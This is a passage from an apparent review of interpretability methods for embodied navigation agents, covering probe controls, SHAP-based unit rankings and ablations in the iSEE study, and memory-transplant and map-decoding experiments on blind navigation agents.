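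Splitting by rollout removes this problem, but a probe can still use features of a familiar kitchen to predict where the bowl was in training. Splitting by scene prevents this too. Dwivedi and colleagues trained their probes in one set of rooms and tested them in another, and Wijmans and colleagues tested their map decoder in buildings that were new to both the agent and the decoder. Lu and colleagues split by rollout. In their LIBERO tasks, everything except the two bowls starts in the same place each time, so the test rollouts closely resemble the training ones. They acknowledge that this made probing easier.

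The number of frames also overstates the amount of evidence. The 20,000 validation frames in the iSEE study come from 42 rollouts. *Probing with Noise* (2022), a study of language embeddings, retrains every probe 50 times and gives a 99% confidence interval for the average score. For an agent, such an interval would reflect randomness in training but not variation in which rollouts were recorded. To estimate that variation, a researcher can resample whole rollouts with replacement and recompute the score each time.

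### The dispute over probe capacity

A large enough neural network can learn to detect bowls from raw pixels. If an early layer of an agent preserves most of the image, a large probe trained on that layer might do the same, and its score would then reflect what the probe learned rather than what the agent had learned.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this risk in language networks. Their main task was to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

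| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the random one, so its extra capacity went mostly into memorising. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4) than on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identities are easier to read there. The same problem could affect comparisons between the 33 vectors that Lu and colleagues took from OpenVLA.

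Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for weak probes. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations *R* reduces uncertainty about the label *T*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations *R*, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. Apart from sampling error, a probe's cross-entropy cannot be lower than *H*(*T* | *R*), so a better probe always gives a closer estimate and a weak probe underestimates the information. On this view, a probe learning the task is no different from the activations encoding the answer. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, because it is part of knowing a language.

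Pimentel and colleagues argue that if every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They accept that a perfect probe would therefore measure a property of language and nothing about the network. Applied to an agent, a perfect probe on a layer that preserves the image would only establish that the image shows how far away the bowl is. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract information, but they don't offer a way to measure this.

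*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the first block of labels uncompressed, both sides train the same probe on it, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. The process repeats with more data each time. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and the first 100 take 1 bit each. If the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. A probe that needs most of the data before it predicts well will produce a much longer code.

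On ELMo's first layer, a large MLP probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the code lengths differed far more, at 96 and 515 kilobits. For agents, each block should consist of whole rollouts, because near-duplicate frames split across blocks will make the code artificially short.

Another problem with selectivity is that accuracy on random tags depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy fell substantially when the probes ran on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe instead did better on random tags with an untrained network (75.7%) than with ELMo (71.2%). Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing networks. It remains a standard recommendation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as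 a baseline for probe accuracy.

Control tasks are also awkward to transfer to agents, which have no vocabulary. A researcher could give every square of floor in every kitchen a fixed random label, so that a probe would have to identify the agent's location and look up its label. This only works if the test rollouts take place in the training kitchens. In new kitchens, every probe would score at chance on the random labels. Memorised locations would not help with the real concept there either, so splitting the data by scene already deals with the risk that a probe relies on them.

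Starting with a linear probe makes particular sense for the iSEE agents because their final layer is also linear, so the probe tests what that layer could read directly. But the GRU also processes its own state nonlinearly at the next step, so a concept that a linear probe misses could still matter. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for benchmark questions in a language model's training data, points out more generally that a failed linear probe is weak evidence of absence. The failure rules out only a linear code at the layer and position tested.

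### What each baseline excludes

An untrained network with the agent's design but random weights still passes its input along in scrambled form, and a probe can often unscramble it. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that probes recover significant information even from random features. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% on real tags with an untrained network, less than a percentage point below its score with ELMo's first layer. Probes also work on some untrained embodied agents, including PointNav agents whose activations predict reachable floor. If a probe scores no higher on the trained agent than on an untrained one, its score is no evidence that training produced the encoding.

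Wijmans and colleagues moved the untrained agent along the trained agent's path, because on its own it would have gone somewhere else. It is also important to check which parts of an "untrained" baseline are actually untrained. One of the iSEE baselines has a random GRU but keeps an image encoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Comparing this baseline with the trained agent isolates the effect of navigation training, but the baseline already has learned visual features. For a VLA, a similar comparison would use the vision and language models as they were before robot training.

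The raw-input baseline gives the probe the agent's observations instead of its activations. If the probe scores the same on both, the network has not made the concept any easier to extract. For an agent with memory, the comparison is fair only if the probe also receives earlier observations. Dwivedi and colleagues ran a related check on their PointNav agents to find out which sensor supplied the information. They replaced the position reading with noise in one run and the image with zeros in another.

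Sometimes a much cruder input is enough to predict a probe's label. *Excess Separability* requires a comparison with the strongest classifier a researcher can build from surface differences between the two sets of examples. For an embodied agent, that classifier could use the step number, the last action and the goal category. Distance to the target tends to fall during a successful rollout, so the step number alone may predict it quite well.

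Shuffling the labels breaks the link between activations and concept, so a probe that still beats chance on the test set points to a leak or a programming error. But shuffling individual frames also destroys the smooth change of labels over time, so the probe can fall to chance in this control even when the real result depends on timing. Wijmans and colleagues used a better control in one experiment by giving the decoder a hidden state from a different rollout. If the researcher also matches the step numbers, any remaining success must come from what rollouts have in common at that stage.

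Some studies of language models use random directions as a control, multiplying the activations by random weights and calculating the AUC of the result. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the AUCs of random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer of six models. Their average is bound to be near 0.5, because reversing a direction turns an AUC of 0.6 into 0.4, so their spread is more informative. A trained probe with an AUC of 0.70 is ten standard deviations above chance if the random directions' AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.02, but only two if it is 0.10. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) therefore standardises its random-direction and random-label controls by their own spreads.

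### Whose path the agent follows

Capable agents take similar routes each time, rarely collide and seldom return to places they have already been, so some labels have very few positive examples. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore recorded a person who explored the rooms thoroughly, bumped into things on purpose and revisited earlier locations. They forced all eight of their networks, trained and untrained, to follow these paths, so each network received the same views and the comparison between them was fair.

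But a forced agent's hidden state reflects a series of moves it would not have chosen. An agent that normally keeps clear of tables may have unusual activations when someone steers it into one. A probe could detect a concept in those activations that never appears in the agent's own rollouts, or miss one that does.

An agent's own rollouts have the opposite problem, especially if the researcher keeps only the successes. Lu and colleagues ran OpenVLA until they had five successful rollouts per task. In these, grasped(bowl) and should-move-towards(plate) become true at about the same moment, so a probe for the subgoal could be detecting the grasp instead. Rollouts in which the robot picks up the wrong bowl would help separate the two. With both kinds of data, a researcher can train the probe on the forced paths and test it on the agent's own.

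| Inference | Control it needs |
|---|---|
| The probe does better than a constant guess | Score of the commonest answer; AUC or balanced accuracy |
| The probe has not copied neighbouring frames | Split by rollout |
| The result holds in unfamiliar rooms | Split by scene |
| The score does not come from elapsed time | Activations from another rollout at the same step; a probe on step number alone |
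| Training produced the encoding | Untrained network on the same paths |
| The network made the concept easier to extract | Same probe on raw observations, with history if the agent has memory |
| The probe did not just memorise | Control task or description length |
| The encoding occurs in normal operation | Test on the agent's own rollouts |
| The concept is absent | Stronger probes and other layers, though absence stays hard to establish |
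| The agent uses the concept | Intervention on the activations; no probe score is enough |

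## iSEE and the units that track targets and obstacles

iSEE, short for Interpretability System for Embodied agEnts, is the study that set out the case for using simulator metadata to interpret agents. Dwivedi and colleagues presented it at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in June 2022. By then researchers had put a lot of work into explaining image models, but little into agents that also have to deal with the layout of a room and the results of their own actions. The study probes an agent's memory for concepts, ranks single units by how much each probe relies on them, and then removes the top-ranked units to see whether the agent gets worse.

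### Four agents and their untrained counterparts

The team trained four agents in AI2-THOR, one for each combination of task (PointNav or ObjectNav) and image encoder. One encoder was a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, and the other was a small convolutional network. Each agent had an untrained counterpart, and all eight networks had a GRU with 512 units.

A person then steered through the rooms and recorded 59 rollouts for training the probes and 42 for validation. The rollouts average about 475 steps, so they are long tours of a room rather than direct trips to a target. Because all eight networks followed the same paths, they could share one set of labels. Each concept has its own boosted-tree probe, so predicting whether the floor is free at 36 points around the agent takes 36 probes per network, or 288 in total.

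The recorded activations and labels are public. The code repository *iSEE* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) also contains a script that trains the probes and one that lists the most relevant units for a chosen concept. Anyone can therefore check the decoding results or try another kind of probe without running a simulator. Repeating the ablations requires a simulator, because the agent has to act again with some units disabled.

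### How Shapley values divide the credit

A boosted-tree probe may combine dozens of units across hundreds of small trees, so it is hard to see from its structure which units matter most. Dwivedi and colleagues used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which applies a game-theory rule for dividing a reward among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the units as the players and the probe's output as the reward.

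Let *N* be the set of all *n* units, and let *v*(*S*) be the probe's expected output when only the activations of the units in *S* are known. The Shapley value of unit *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when unit *i* joins the set. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the units of *S* come before *i*. In other words, the formula reveals the units one at a time, records how much the output changes when unit *i* appears, and averages this over all orderings.

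Suppose a probe for target visibility uses only two units, A and B. On one frame, its expected output is 0.2 when neither unit's value is known, 0.6 when only A's is known, 0.3 when only B's is known, and 0.8 when both are known.

| Order | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| B, then A | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.15 |

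A's value is 0.45 and B's is 0.15. They add up to 0.60, the difference between the probe's output on this frame (0.8) and its output with no information (0.2). The values always add up to this difference, a property that Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) call local accuracy in *Explainable AI for Trees*. Their other main requirement is consistency, which means that a unit's value must not go down if the model changes so that the unit contributes more. They show that an older shortcut for trees, which follows only the order of the splits in the tree, violates consistency.

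With 512 units there are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible sets, so nobody can evaluate the formula term by term. Lundberg and colleagues found an algorithm that uses the structure of trees to compute exact values in a practical amount of time. Researchers usually have to estimate the values from random samples for other kinds of probes, which is a good reason to use boosted trees in a study that needs a ranking for every concept.

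A Shapley value applies to a single frame, so to rank the units for a concept, researchers usually average each unit's absolute Shapley values across all frames. The iSEE code also plots each top unit with one dot per frame, which shows whether high activations push the prediction up or down.

### Why a high rank is not evidence of use

The ranking explains only the probe's predictions, and the agent's own action layer may give almost no weight to the top-ranked unit. Some unit will also rank first even if the probe is barely better than chance, so how informative the ranking is depends on the probe's accuracy.

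Correlated units are also a problem because a unit can get credit from a probe that ignores it. Suppose a probe outputs the activation of unit A and ignores unit B, but the two units have a correlation of 0.9. Both average 0 and have the same variance, and on one frame both equal 1. If only B is known, the best guess for A is 0.9, so *v*({B}) = 0.9. The formula then gives A a value of 0.55 and B a value of 0.45.

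That calculation uses conditional averages, which use the known units' values to estimate the unknown ones. Marginal averages instead treat the units as independent. They would give A the full 1 and B nothing, which is correct for this probe. But *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that marginal averages require running the model on combinations of values that may be physically impossible. In an agent, these would be hidden states that no sequence of images could produce.

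Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), most methods that score inputs have the same difficulty when the inputs depend on each other. *Feature Importance* (2023) is more critical of the idea that sharing credit solves the problem, because a feature with no functional relationship to the outcome can then receive a large value. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the proposed fixes introduce further complications, such as a need for causal reasoning. The units of a GRU feed into one another at every step, so they are likely to be strongly correlated.

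*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) tested similar rankings on a multilingual language model, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In about half of them, one type of probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than another type did with the best-first ranking from its own method. A probe's accuracy on its top units is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is good.

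They also tried a ranking that needs no probe. For a yes-or-no concept it scores unit *k* by

*r*ₖ = | mean of *h*ₖ when the concept is true − mean of *h*ₖ when it is false |

This simple score did not excel at picking units for a probe. But when Antverg and Belinkov altered the chosen units inside the language model, they found that the model used the score's picks more than those from either probe-based ranking. The score is easy to apply to the released iSEE activations, and it would be worth checking whether it selects the same units as SHAP.

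Shapley values can also measure an agent's reliance on a unit directly, if *v*(*S*) is the performance of the network itself. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) did this for image classifiers in *Neuron Shapley*, defining *v*(*S*) as the classifier's accuracy when the output of every filter outside *S* is fixed at its average. In a network of 17,216 filters, removing the ten with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

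The drawback is the amount of computation required. On a smaller network, their faster algorithm still needed up to 10,000 samples for most filters, compared with about 100,000 for the basic method. In a classifier, each sample is a quick test on a batch of images, but in an agent it would be a fresh set of rollouts. Ranking units with a probe and then ablating only the top few, as in iSEE, takes much less computation but may miss an important unit that the probe ranks low.

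### What the ObjectNav agent encodes

The better ObjectNav agent, which reached its target in 45.8% of rollouts, receives only the camera image and the name of the target. A probe on its hidden state predicted free floor straight ahead with a correlation of 0.45 and an AUC of 0.75. This is clearly better than chance, but the probe still makes many errors, considering that the agent has to avoid furniture.

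The hidden state also contained information about whether the target was visible and whether the agent had been in the same place before. Visibility is more obviously useful, because the agent must decide when to stop. Visit history could help the agent avoid searching the same place twice. A single camera image doesn't show where the agent has been, so the GRU must have carried that information over from earlier steps.

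Collisions were hard to decode, unlike in the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues, whose memory encodes them strongly. The probes are unlikely to have lacked examples, since the person at the controls had bumped into things on purpose. A plausible but untested explanation is that an agent with a camera has less need to remember a bump, because the obstacle is usually in view.

SHAP then ranked the 512 units by how much each contributed to predicting free floor at the nearest point ahead, and did the same for target visibility. Dwivedi and colleagues singled out units 10 and 402. These numbers are arbitrary because the units in a GRU have no inherent order, and a second agent trained from a different random start would use different units.

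### Removing the target and obstacle units

When Dwivedi and colleagues removed the ten units that ranked highest for target visibility, the ObjectNav agent's performance fell more than when they removed 50 units at random. If they drew the random units from all 512, the 50 would on average have included about one of the ten.

Random units are a fairly weak control. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, notes that removing a single neuron from an image classifier usually has little effect, and that a neuron's selectivity for one class of image does not correlate strongly with the effect of removing it. Removing ten very active units with large outgoing weights might impair an agent whatever concept they encode. Better controls would be other units that are equally active, or the top units for an unrelated concept.

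Removing the reachability units comes close to that second comparison, and it raised the ObjectNav agent's success rate. This makes the damage from removing the target units more convincing, since removing high-ranking units doesn't always hurt the agent. But the result fits poorly with the idea that the agent relies on its reachability units to get around.

Chance could explain a small rise. If each condition had 500 rollouts, a success rate near 46% would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and two independent sets of rollouts could differ by about 6 points without any real effect. Running both conditions from the same starting positions would narrow this range.

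The scores may also be poor at detecting the damage. An agent that bumps into a table in AI2-THOR loses one step but can still reach the target, so its success rate may not change. SPL depends on the distance travelled, which a failed move doesn't increase. Of the three measures in the study, only rollout length counts the wasted step. The number of failed moves per rollout would be a more direct measure of whether the agent had lost track of obstacles.

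The units might also make the agent too cautious, so that it turns away from narrow gaps that lead to the target. Or they might encode free floor as a by-product of something else, while the agent uses other units to avoid obstacles. An increase in success is compatible with all of these explanations.

*Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of a Minecraft agent called VPT, describes a related problem from earlier work. Researchers had replaced the output of each attention head, a component of the network, with its average. One head clearly affected the agent's scores for the "attack" action, but removing it did not change how well the agent completed its task. The 2024 paper also found that removing a single output had no effect on frames where the agent was already certain to attack or certain not to, and a greater effect when the agent was undecided. A unit could therefore influence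 many of an agent's close decisions without visibly changing its success rate.

### What the PointNav agent was given

The PointNav agents were much better at their task, and the best succeeded in 92.5% of rollouts. Their hidden states predicted which parts of the floor were free, but so did those of the untrained agents, so the prediction score can't be attributed to navigation training.

Dwivedi and colleagues traced the information to the agent's inputs by disabling the position sensor and the camera in turn. Even a GRU with random weights passes this information on.

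An image alone could plausibly reveal free floor. In *Simple but Effective*, Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes on frozen image encoders that had never been trained to navigate, with no agent or GRU. Using frames and metadata from AI2-THOR, they trained the probes to predict how many 0.25-metre steps an agent could take before it hit something, with 11 possible answers from 0 to "10 or more". The probe was right 28.7% of the time with an encoder trained on ImageNet, and 31.5% with CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images and their captions. These scores are modest, but the task is harder than the one in iSEE, where the probe only has to decide whether a particular point is free.

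The position reading could also contribute. If an agent tries to move forward and its distance to the goal stays the same, something is probably in the way. A network that retains the last two readings therefore has some evidence of the obstacle even with its camera off, and a random GRU retains some of its recent input.

iSEE's probes could predict how far the PointNav agent was from its starting point. SHAP showed that this prediction relied partly on the same units that encode distance to the target, which the agent receives as an input. The result therefore may not show that the agent monitors its own progress.

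The two distances are linked by geometry. Let *D* be the distance from the start to the target and *R* the distance that remains. The distance from the start, *Q*, must then satisfy

|*D* − *R*| ≤ *Q* ≤ *D* + *R*

On a straight path to the target, *Q* equals *D* − *R*. If the target was 5 metres away and 3 metres remain, the agent has come 2 metres. On a winding path with the same distances, *Q* could be anything from 2 to 8 metres. A probe can often estimate the distance covered fairly well from the remaining distance, even if the network doesn't encode the distance covered separately. To rule this out, a researcher could compare frames with the same values of *D* and *R* and check whether the probe still predicts *Q*.

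Other agents seem to keep track of their position only when training requires it. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studied recurrent agents that had to find food and water in a large simulated world. Some were also trained on path integration, which means working out one's position by adding up one's movements. Without that objective, a probe could decode the agent's position on the map no better than chance.

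When Dwivedi and colleagues removed six of the target-distance units, the PointNav agent's performance dropped sharply. Those six are just over 1% of the GRU's units, so the agent must depend heavily on a small part of its memory. It needs the remaining distance to know when to stop, and the ablation shows that these units are important for carrying that information from the sensor to the actions. The finding is less informative about what the agent learned to infer, because removing the units has much the same effect as damaging the sensor.

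### How much weight the findings can bear

The human-driven paths can't show whether an agent represents its own plans, because a person chose the next ten moves on each path.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests specifically for plans in an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The researchers trained linear probes to predict which squares the agent will later step onto and in which direction it will later push each box. Because these labels depend on what the agent does later, they had to test the probes on 1,000 rollouts in which the agent made its own moves. They also compared each score with a raw-observation baseline. This comparison is much easier in Sokoban than in a simulated kitchen because Sokoban is a small grid with simple images.

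iSEE's ablations don't have the problem of forced paths, because the agent acts for itself while its units are disabled. But the units came from rankings made on the forced paths. If the agent uses other units for the same concept when it is in control, the ablation will have missed them. This might also help explain why removing the reachability units did no harm.

The small number of agents is a harder limitation to address. iSEE examined one trained network for each combination of task and encoder, so it is unknown whether another training run would also encode target visibility in so few units that removing ten would disrupt it. Another network could spread the same information over a hundred units, and removing ten would then have little effect. Repeating the training five or ten times and comparing how many units must be removed to lower the success rate by a given amount would settle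 this.

The ObjectNav agent's low success rate was normal for the time. Khandelwal and colleagues trained agents with a frozen encoder and a 512-unit GRU for RoboTHOR, a related set of simulated apartments. The agents succeeded in 47% of test rollouts with CLIP features and 34% with ImageNet features. Still, a concept that is missing or weak in such an agent may be one reason it fails, and a more capable agent could well encode it.

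Many of the concepts are also correlated. AI2-THOR's visibility label already depends on nearness, and an agent close to a visible target is often about to stop. Removing a unit that ranks high for visibility might lower the success rate because the agent has lost information about the target's distance, or because it has lost part of its tendency to stop. Examining the failed rollouts would help show whether the agent walks past a bowl in plain view or finds the bowl and doesn't stop, which are different problems.

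### Extensions since 2022

Nobody appears to have published a replication of iSEE's ablations on new agents. The closest extension of its probes is *A General Purpose Supervisory Signal for Embodied Agents*, published from the Allen Institute for AI in December 2022. Singh, Salvador and colleagues, including Aniruddha Kembhavi, who was also an author of iSEE, used simulator metadata to train agents and then to test what the training had changed.

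At sampled steps of training, their program turned the simulator's record into a scene graph. The graph's nodes are the agent, the room and the objects seen so far, and its links are relations such as "sees", "on" and "contains". Each object also carries its position relative to the agent. An extra training objective required the agent's GRU output to match the graph for the current step more closely than graphs from other steps and other rollouts. This is difficult because graphs from neighbouring steps differ only slightly. The agent never receives the graph, so it can run without the metadata after training.

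In houses the agents had not seen before, the ObjectNav success rate rose from 62.4% with reinforcement learning alone to 70.8% with the scene graph. The agent trained with the graph also wrongly signaled less often that it had found the target. In RoboTHOR, it did so in 14.9% of rollouts, compared with 45% for the agent trained without the graph.

Singh and colleagues then ran both agents along fixed paths and trained linear probes on their GRU outputs, much as in iSEE. The probes predicted which kinds of object were visible, which the agent had seen earlier in the rollout, and whether the floor was free at points 1, 1.5 and 2 metres away. Probes on the graph-trained agent scored higher for nearly every kind of object. They also scored higher for free floor in every direction, especially behind the agent, outside the camera's view.

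The gain on visible objects is unsurprising because "sees" is one of the relations in the graph. The gain on free floor is more informative because the graph has no entry for it, but the furniture positions still give a good idea of where the floor is occupied. The paths ran through houses from the agents' training set, so some of the agents' information about what lay behind them could have been memorized during training.

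In one comparison, a concept's importance to one agent was a poor guide to what would improve another. Target visibility was among the concepts that iSEE decoded, and the ten units for it were important to the agent. But when Singh and colleagues gave an agent the extra task of predicting which objects were visible at each step, its success rate was 54.8%, compared with 62.4% for the agent with no extra task. They suspect that the training signal was poor because most objects are out of view at any given moment.

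Later work has also decoded first and intervened afterwards. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) trained recurrent agents in random mazes on a 10-by-10 grid. When an agent reaches the goal, it goes back to the start with its memory intact, so it can use what it learned on the first trip. The researchers looked for directions in the hidden state that correlate with the agent's behaviour, then altered the hidden state to test whether the relationship was causal. They worked with combinations of units, so they didn't have to assume that a few individual units encode each concept.

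The agents have also changed a good deal. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) reports a success rate of 84% and an SPL of 0.52 in AI2-THOR, compared with 45.8% and 0.23 for the iSEE agent, though the two tests were set up differently. The newer system uses written rules to choose among separate components for navigation, perception, memory and checking a possible target. Because a separate component checks whether the target is present, there is less need to search for a target-visibility unit.

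Agents that follow written directions are increasingly built as single large networks based on vision-language models. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) interprets and steers agents of this type. According to the paper, earlier interventional work on whether such networks rely on the relevant parts of an image focused on robot arms.

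## Maps and collisions in the memory of navigation agents

An agent that backs out of a dead end has to remember something about places it can no longer sense, or it may go straight back in. Wijmans and colleagues asked whether a network will build a map of a building when training rewards it only for reaching goals. They use "map" to mean any spatial representation that supports intelligent navigation, such as taking shortcuts.

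### Navigation without a camera

An animal that finds its way home might be using landmarks, smells or the stars instead of a map, and an experimenter can't easily take all of these away. In Habitat, Wijmans and colleagues left these cues out of the agent's input. Their "blind" agents receive the goal's coordinates, their own position and heading relative to the start, and their last action. They also receive a signal when they are within half a metre of the goal, because without it they did not learn to stop reliably. The position readings contain no errors, unlike a physical robot's. The agents receive no direct information about walls or furniture.

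The agents trained in 483 scanned buildings for about 2 billion steps. A successful stop earned a reward of 2.5, and every other step earned

*r*ₜ = *d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₊₁ − 0.001

where *d* is the walking distance to the goal. A full 0.25-metre step along the shortest path therefore earned 0.249.

The 95.1% success rate and 62.9% SPL come from 1,008 rollouts in 18 buildings that the agents had never encountered, with goals up to 30 metres away. For comparison, Wijmans and colleagues wrote a program that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it gets past. They also told it whether left or right was the better way round each wall. It always reached the goal, but its SPL was 46%.

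The trained agents also spend most of a rollout near a wall, although the reward favours direct paths. This makes sense for an agent that can only find obstacles by bumping into them. When Wijmans and colleagues instead trained a blind agent in one building with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths and did not follow walls. Its SPL in that building was 99%, and its success rate in new buildings was zero.

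### Ten units that indicate collisions

The agents have no collision sensor, but two successive position readings can reveal a blocked move, as in the iSEE PointNav agents.

A linear probe on the LSTM's memory identified whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy. The memory contains 3,072 numbers, since the LSTM has three layers of 512 units and each unit has two values. To find out how many of these the probe needed, the researchers retrained it with an added penalty on its weights:

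*L* + λ Σ |*w*ᵢ|

This penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful units towards zero. The probe was still 96% accurate when it used only the ten units with the largest weights.

Wijmans and colleagues plotted these ten units in two dimensions and found four clusters: one of collisions, one of successful forward moves, and two of turns. The turn clusters are easy to explain because the agent receives its last action as an input. A cylindrical agent can't hit anything by turning on the spot, so a probe given only the last action could classify every turn correctly. Accuracy on forward moves alone would be a better test of collision detection. An untrained LSTM would also be a useful control, since it might retain both position readings.

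The result is still much stronger than the one for iSEE's sighted agents, whose collisions Dwivedi and colleagues found hard to decode. To test whether the blind agents use these ten units to follow walls, a researcher would have to disable the units and check whether the agents lose contact with the wall.

### How far back the memory reaches

To measure how much of the past an agent uses, Wijmans and colleagues limited its memory to the last *k* observations. At each step, they reset the LSTM's state to zeros and fed the network only those observations.

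The agent receives the goal and its position at every step, so it still has both after the reset but loses the record of earlier moves and collisions. Since performance kept rising up to about 1,000 steps, collisions from hundreds of steps earlier probably still affect the route.

The figure of 1,000 is approximate because the reset puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation. Its memory resembles that of an agent that started *k* steps ago, but such an agent might have chosen different moves. Wijmans and colleagues therefore also trained agents with a fixed memory limit from the start. These agents did better than the original ones at the same limit, but even at 256 steps, the longest limit that was feasible to train, they did not match an agent with unlimited memory.

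### Giving one agent's memory to another

In 1973, Emil Menzel published experiments in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. When released, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's route. Wijmans and colleagues built a version of this experiment for agents, which requires copying a memory exactly and restarting in the same building.

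A blind agent travels from a start *S* to a target *T*. Wijmans and colleagues then copy its final LSTM state into a second blind agent, which must also travel from *S* to *T*. The second agent has the same design but was trained separately to navigate with a transplanted memory. They call it a "probe", though it is a complete navigation agent rather than a small model that predicts labels.

The second agent's SPL was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first, but the memory explains only part of the difference. The researchers had to leave out rollouts in which the first agent never reached *T*. Without those failures, the first agent's SPL would be about 66%. The researchers also trained second agents that started with a memory of all zeros. These scored about 72%, 13 points below the ones with a real memory, which is a better estimate of what the memory contributed.

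Another control used the memory of an untrained LSTM moved along the first agent's path. This memory helped no more than the zeros did, so the first agent must have learned to store useful information about its route. The first agent's memory was also equally useful for the journey from *T* back to *S*. A stored list of actions to repeat would not explain this.

The second agents saved distance partly by skipping excursions, which are stretches of path that roughly form a loop. To measure this, let *D*(*A*, *B*) be the average distance from each point on path *A* to the nearest point on path *B*. The score is

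excursion removal = *D*(first, second) − *D*(second, first)

Suppose the first agent walks 4 metres east but detours 2 metres north and back at the halfway point. The second walks the same 4 metres without the detour. With one point per metre, the first path has nine points. Three of them are off the second path, by 1, 2 and 1 metres, so *D*(first, second) is 4/9, or 0.44. Every point on the second path is also on the first, so *D*(second, first) is 0 and the score is 0.44.

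| Memory given to the second agent | *S* to *T* | *T* to *S* |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| From an untrained agent | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| From the trained agent | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The second agents also crossed floor that the first had never visited. In rollouts where the first agent's SPL was below average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 0.55 metres on the return journey. These distances are only one or two forward steps, which suggests cutting corners more than crossing unexplored rooms. But the averages include stretches where the two agents went the same way, so some shortcuts were probably larger.

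In a further test, Wijmans and colleagues removed the second agent's position readings as well, leaving it only the transplanted memory and its own last action. It still often completed journeys of up to 5 metres. The return journey was easier, partly because the agent began facing away from the route and could make progress by turning round.

### Decoding the floor plan

Habitat can determine which parts of the floor are free throughout a building, including places the agent has never been. Wijmans and colleagues used this information to train and score their map decoder, limiting its predictions to within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The agent is 0.2 metres wide, so it never touched most of this area.

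Over 5,000 rollouts in new buildings, the average IoU was 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% with the untrained agent's. The maps are rough, since two regions of equal size with an IoU of 32.5% share only about half their area. Still, the trained agent's memory clearly contains more information about the floor plan than the untrained agent's.

When the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often predicted another parallel to it, as in a corridor. The decoder could have inferred the second wall from patterns it had learned about buildings in general.

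A useful extra baseline would give the decoder the agent's route as a list of positions. Every position on the route is free floor, and the route's shape can be used to infer a good deal about the walls beside it. If the decoder did as well with this list as with the trained memory, the memory might hold a record of the route rather than a map. The transplant results make it less likely that the memory holds only such a record, since the second agents left the route to take shortcuts, but they could have learned some of that skill in their own training.

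Wijmans and colleagues also distinguish their claim from a stricter neuroscience definition of "cognitive map". Under that definition, an agent must be able to reach a goal from any starting point without being told where it is starting, and the map must depend on particular kinds of brain cells. They don't claim that their agents meet either requirement.

### Detours missing from memory

The researchers also trained decoders to recover the agent's earlier positions from its current memory. The average error for the agent's position 100 steps earlier was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when the decoder received a memory from a different rollout.

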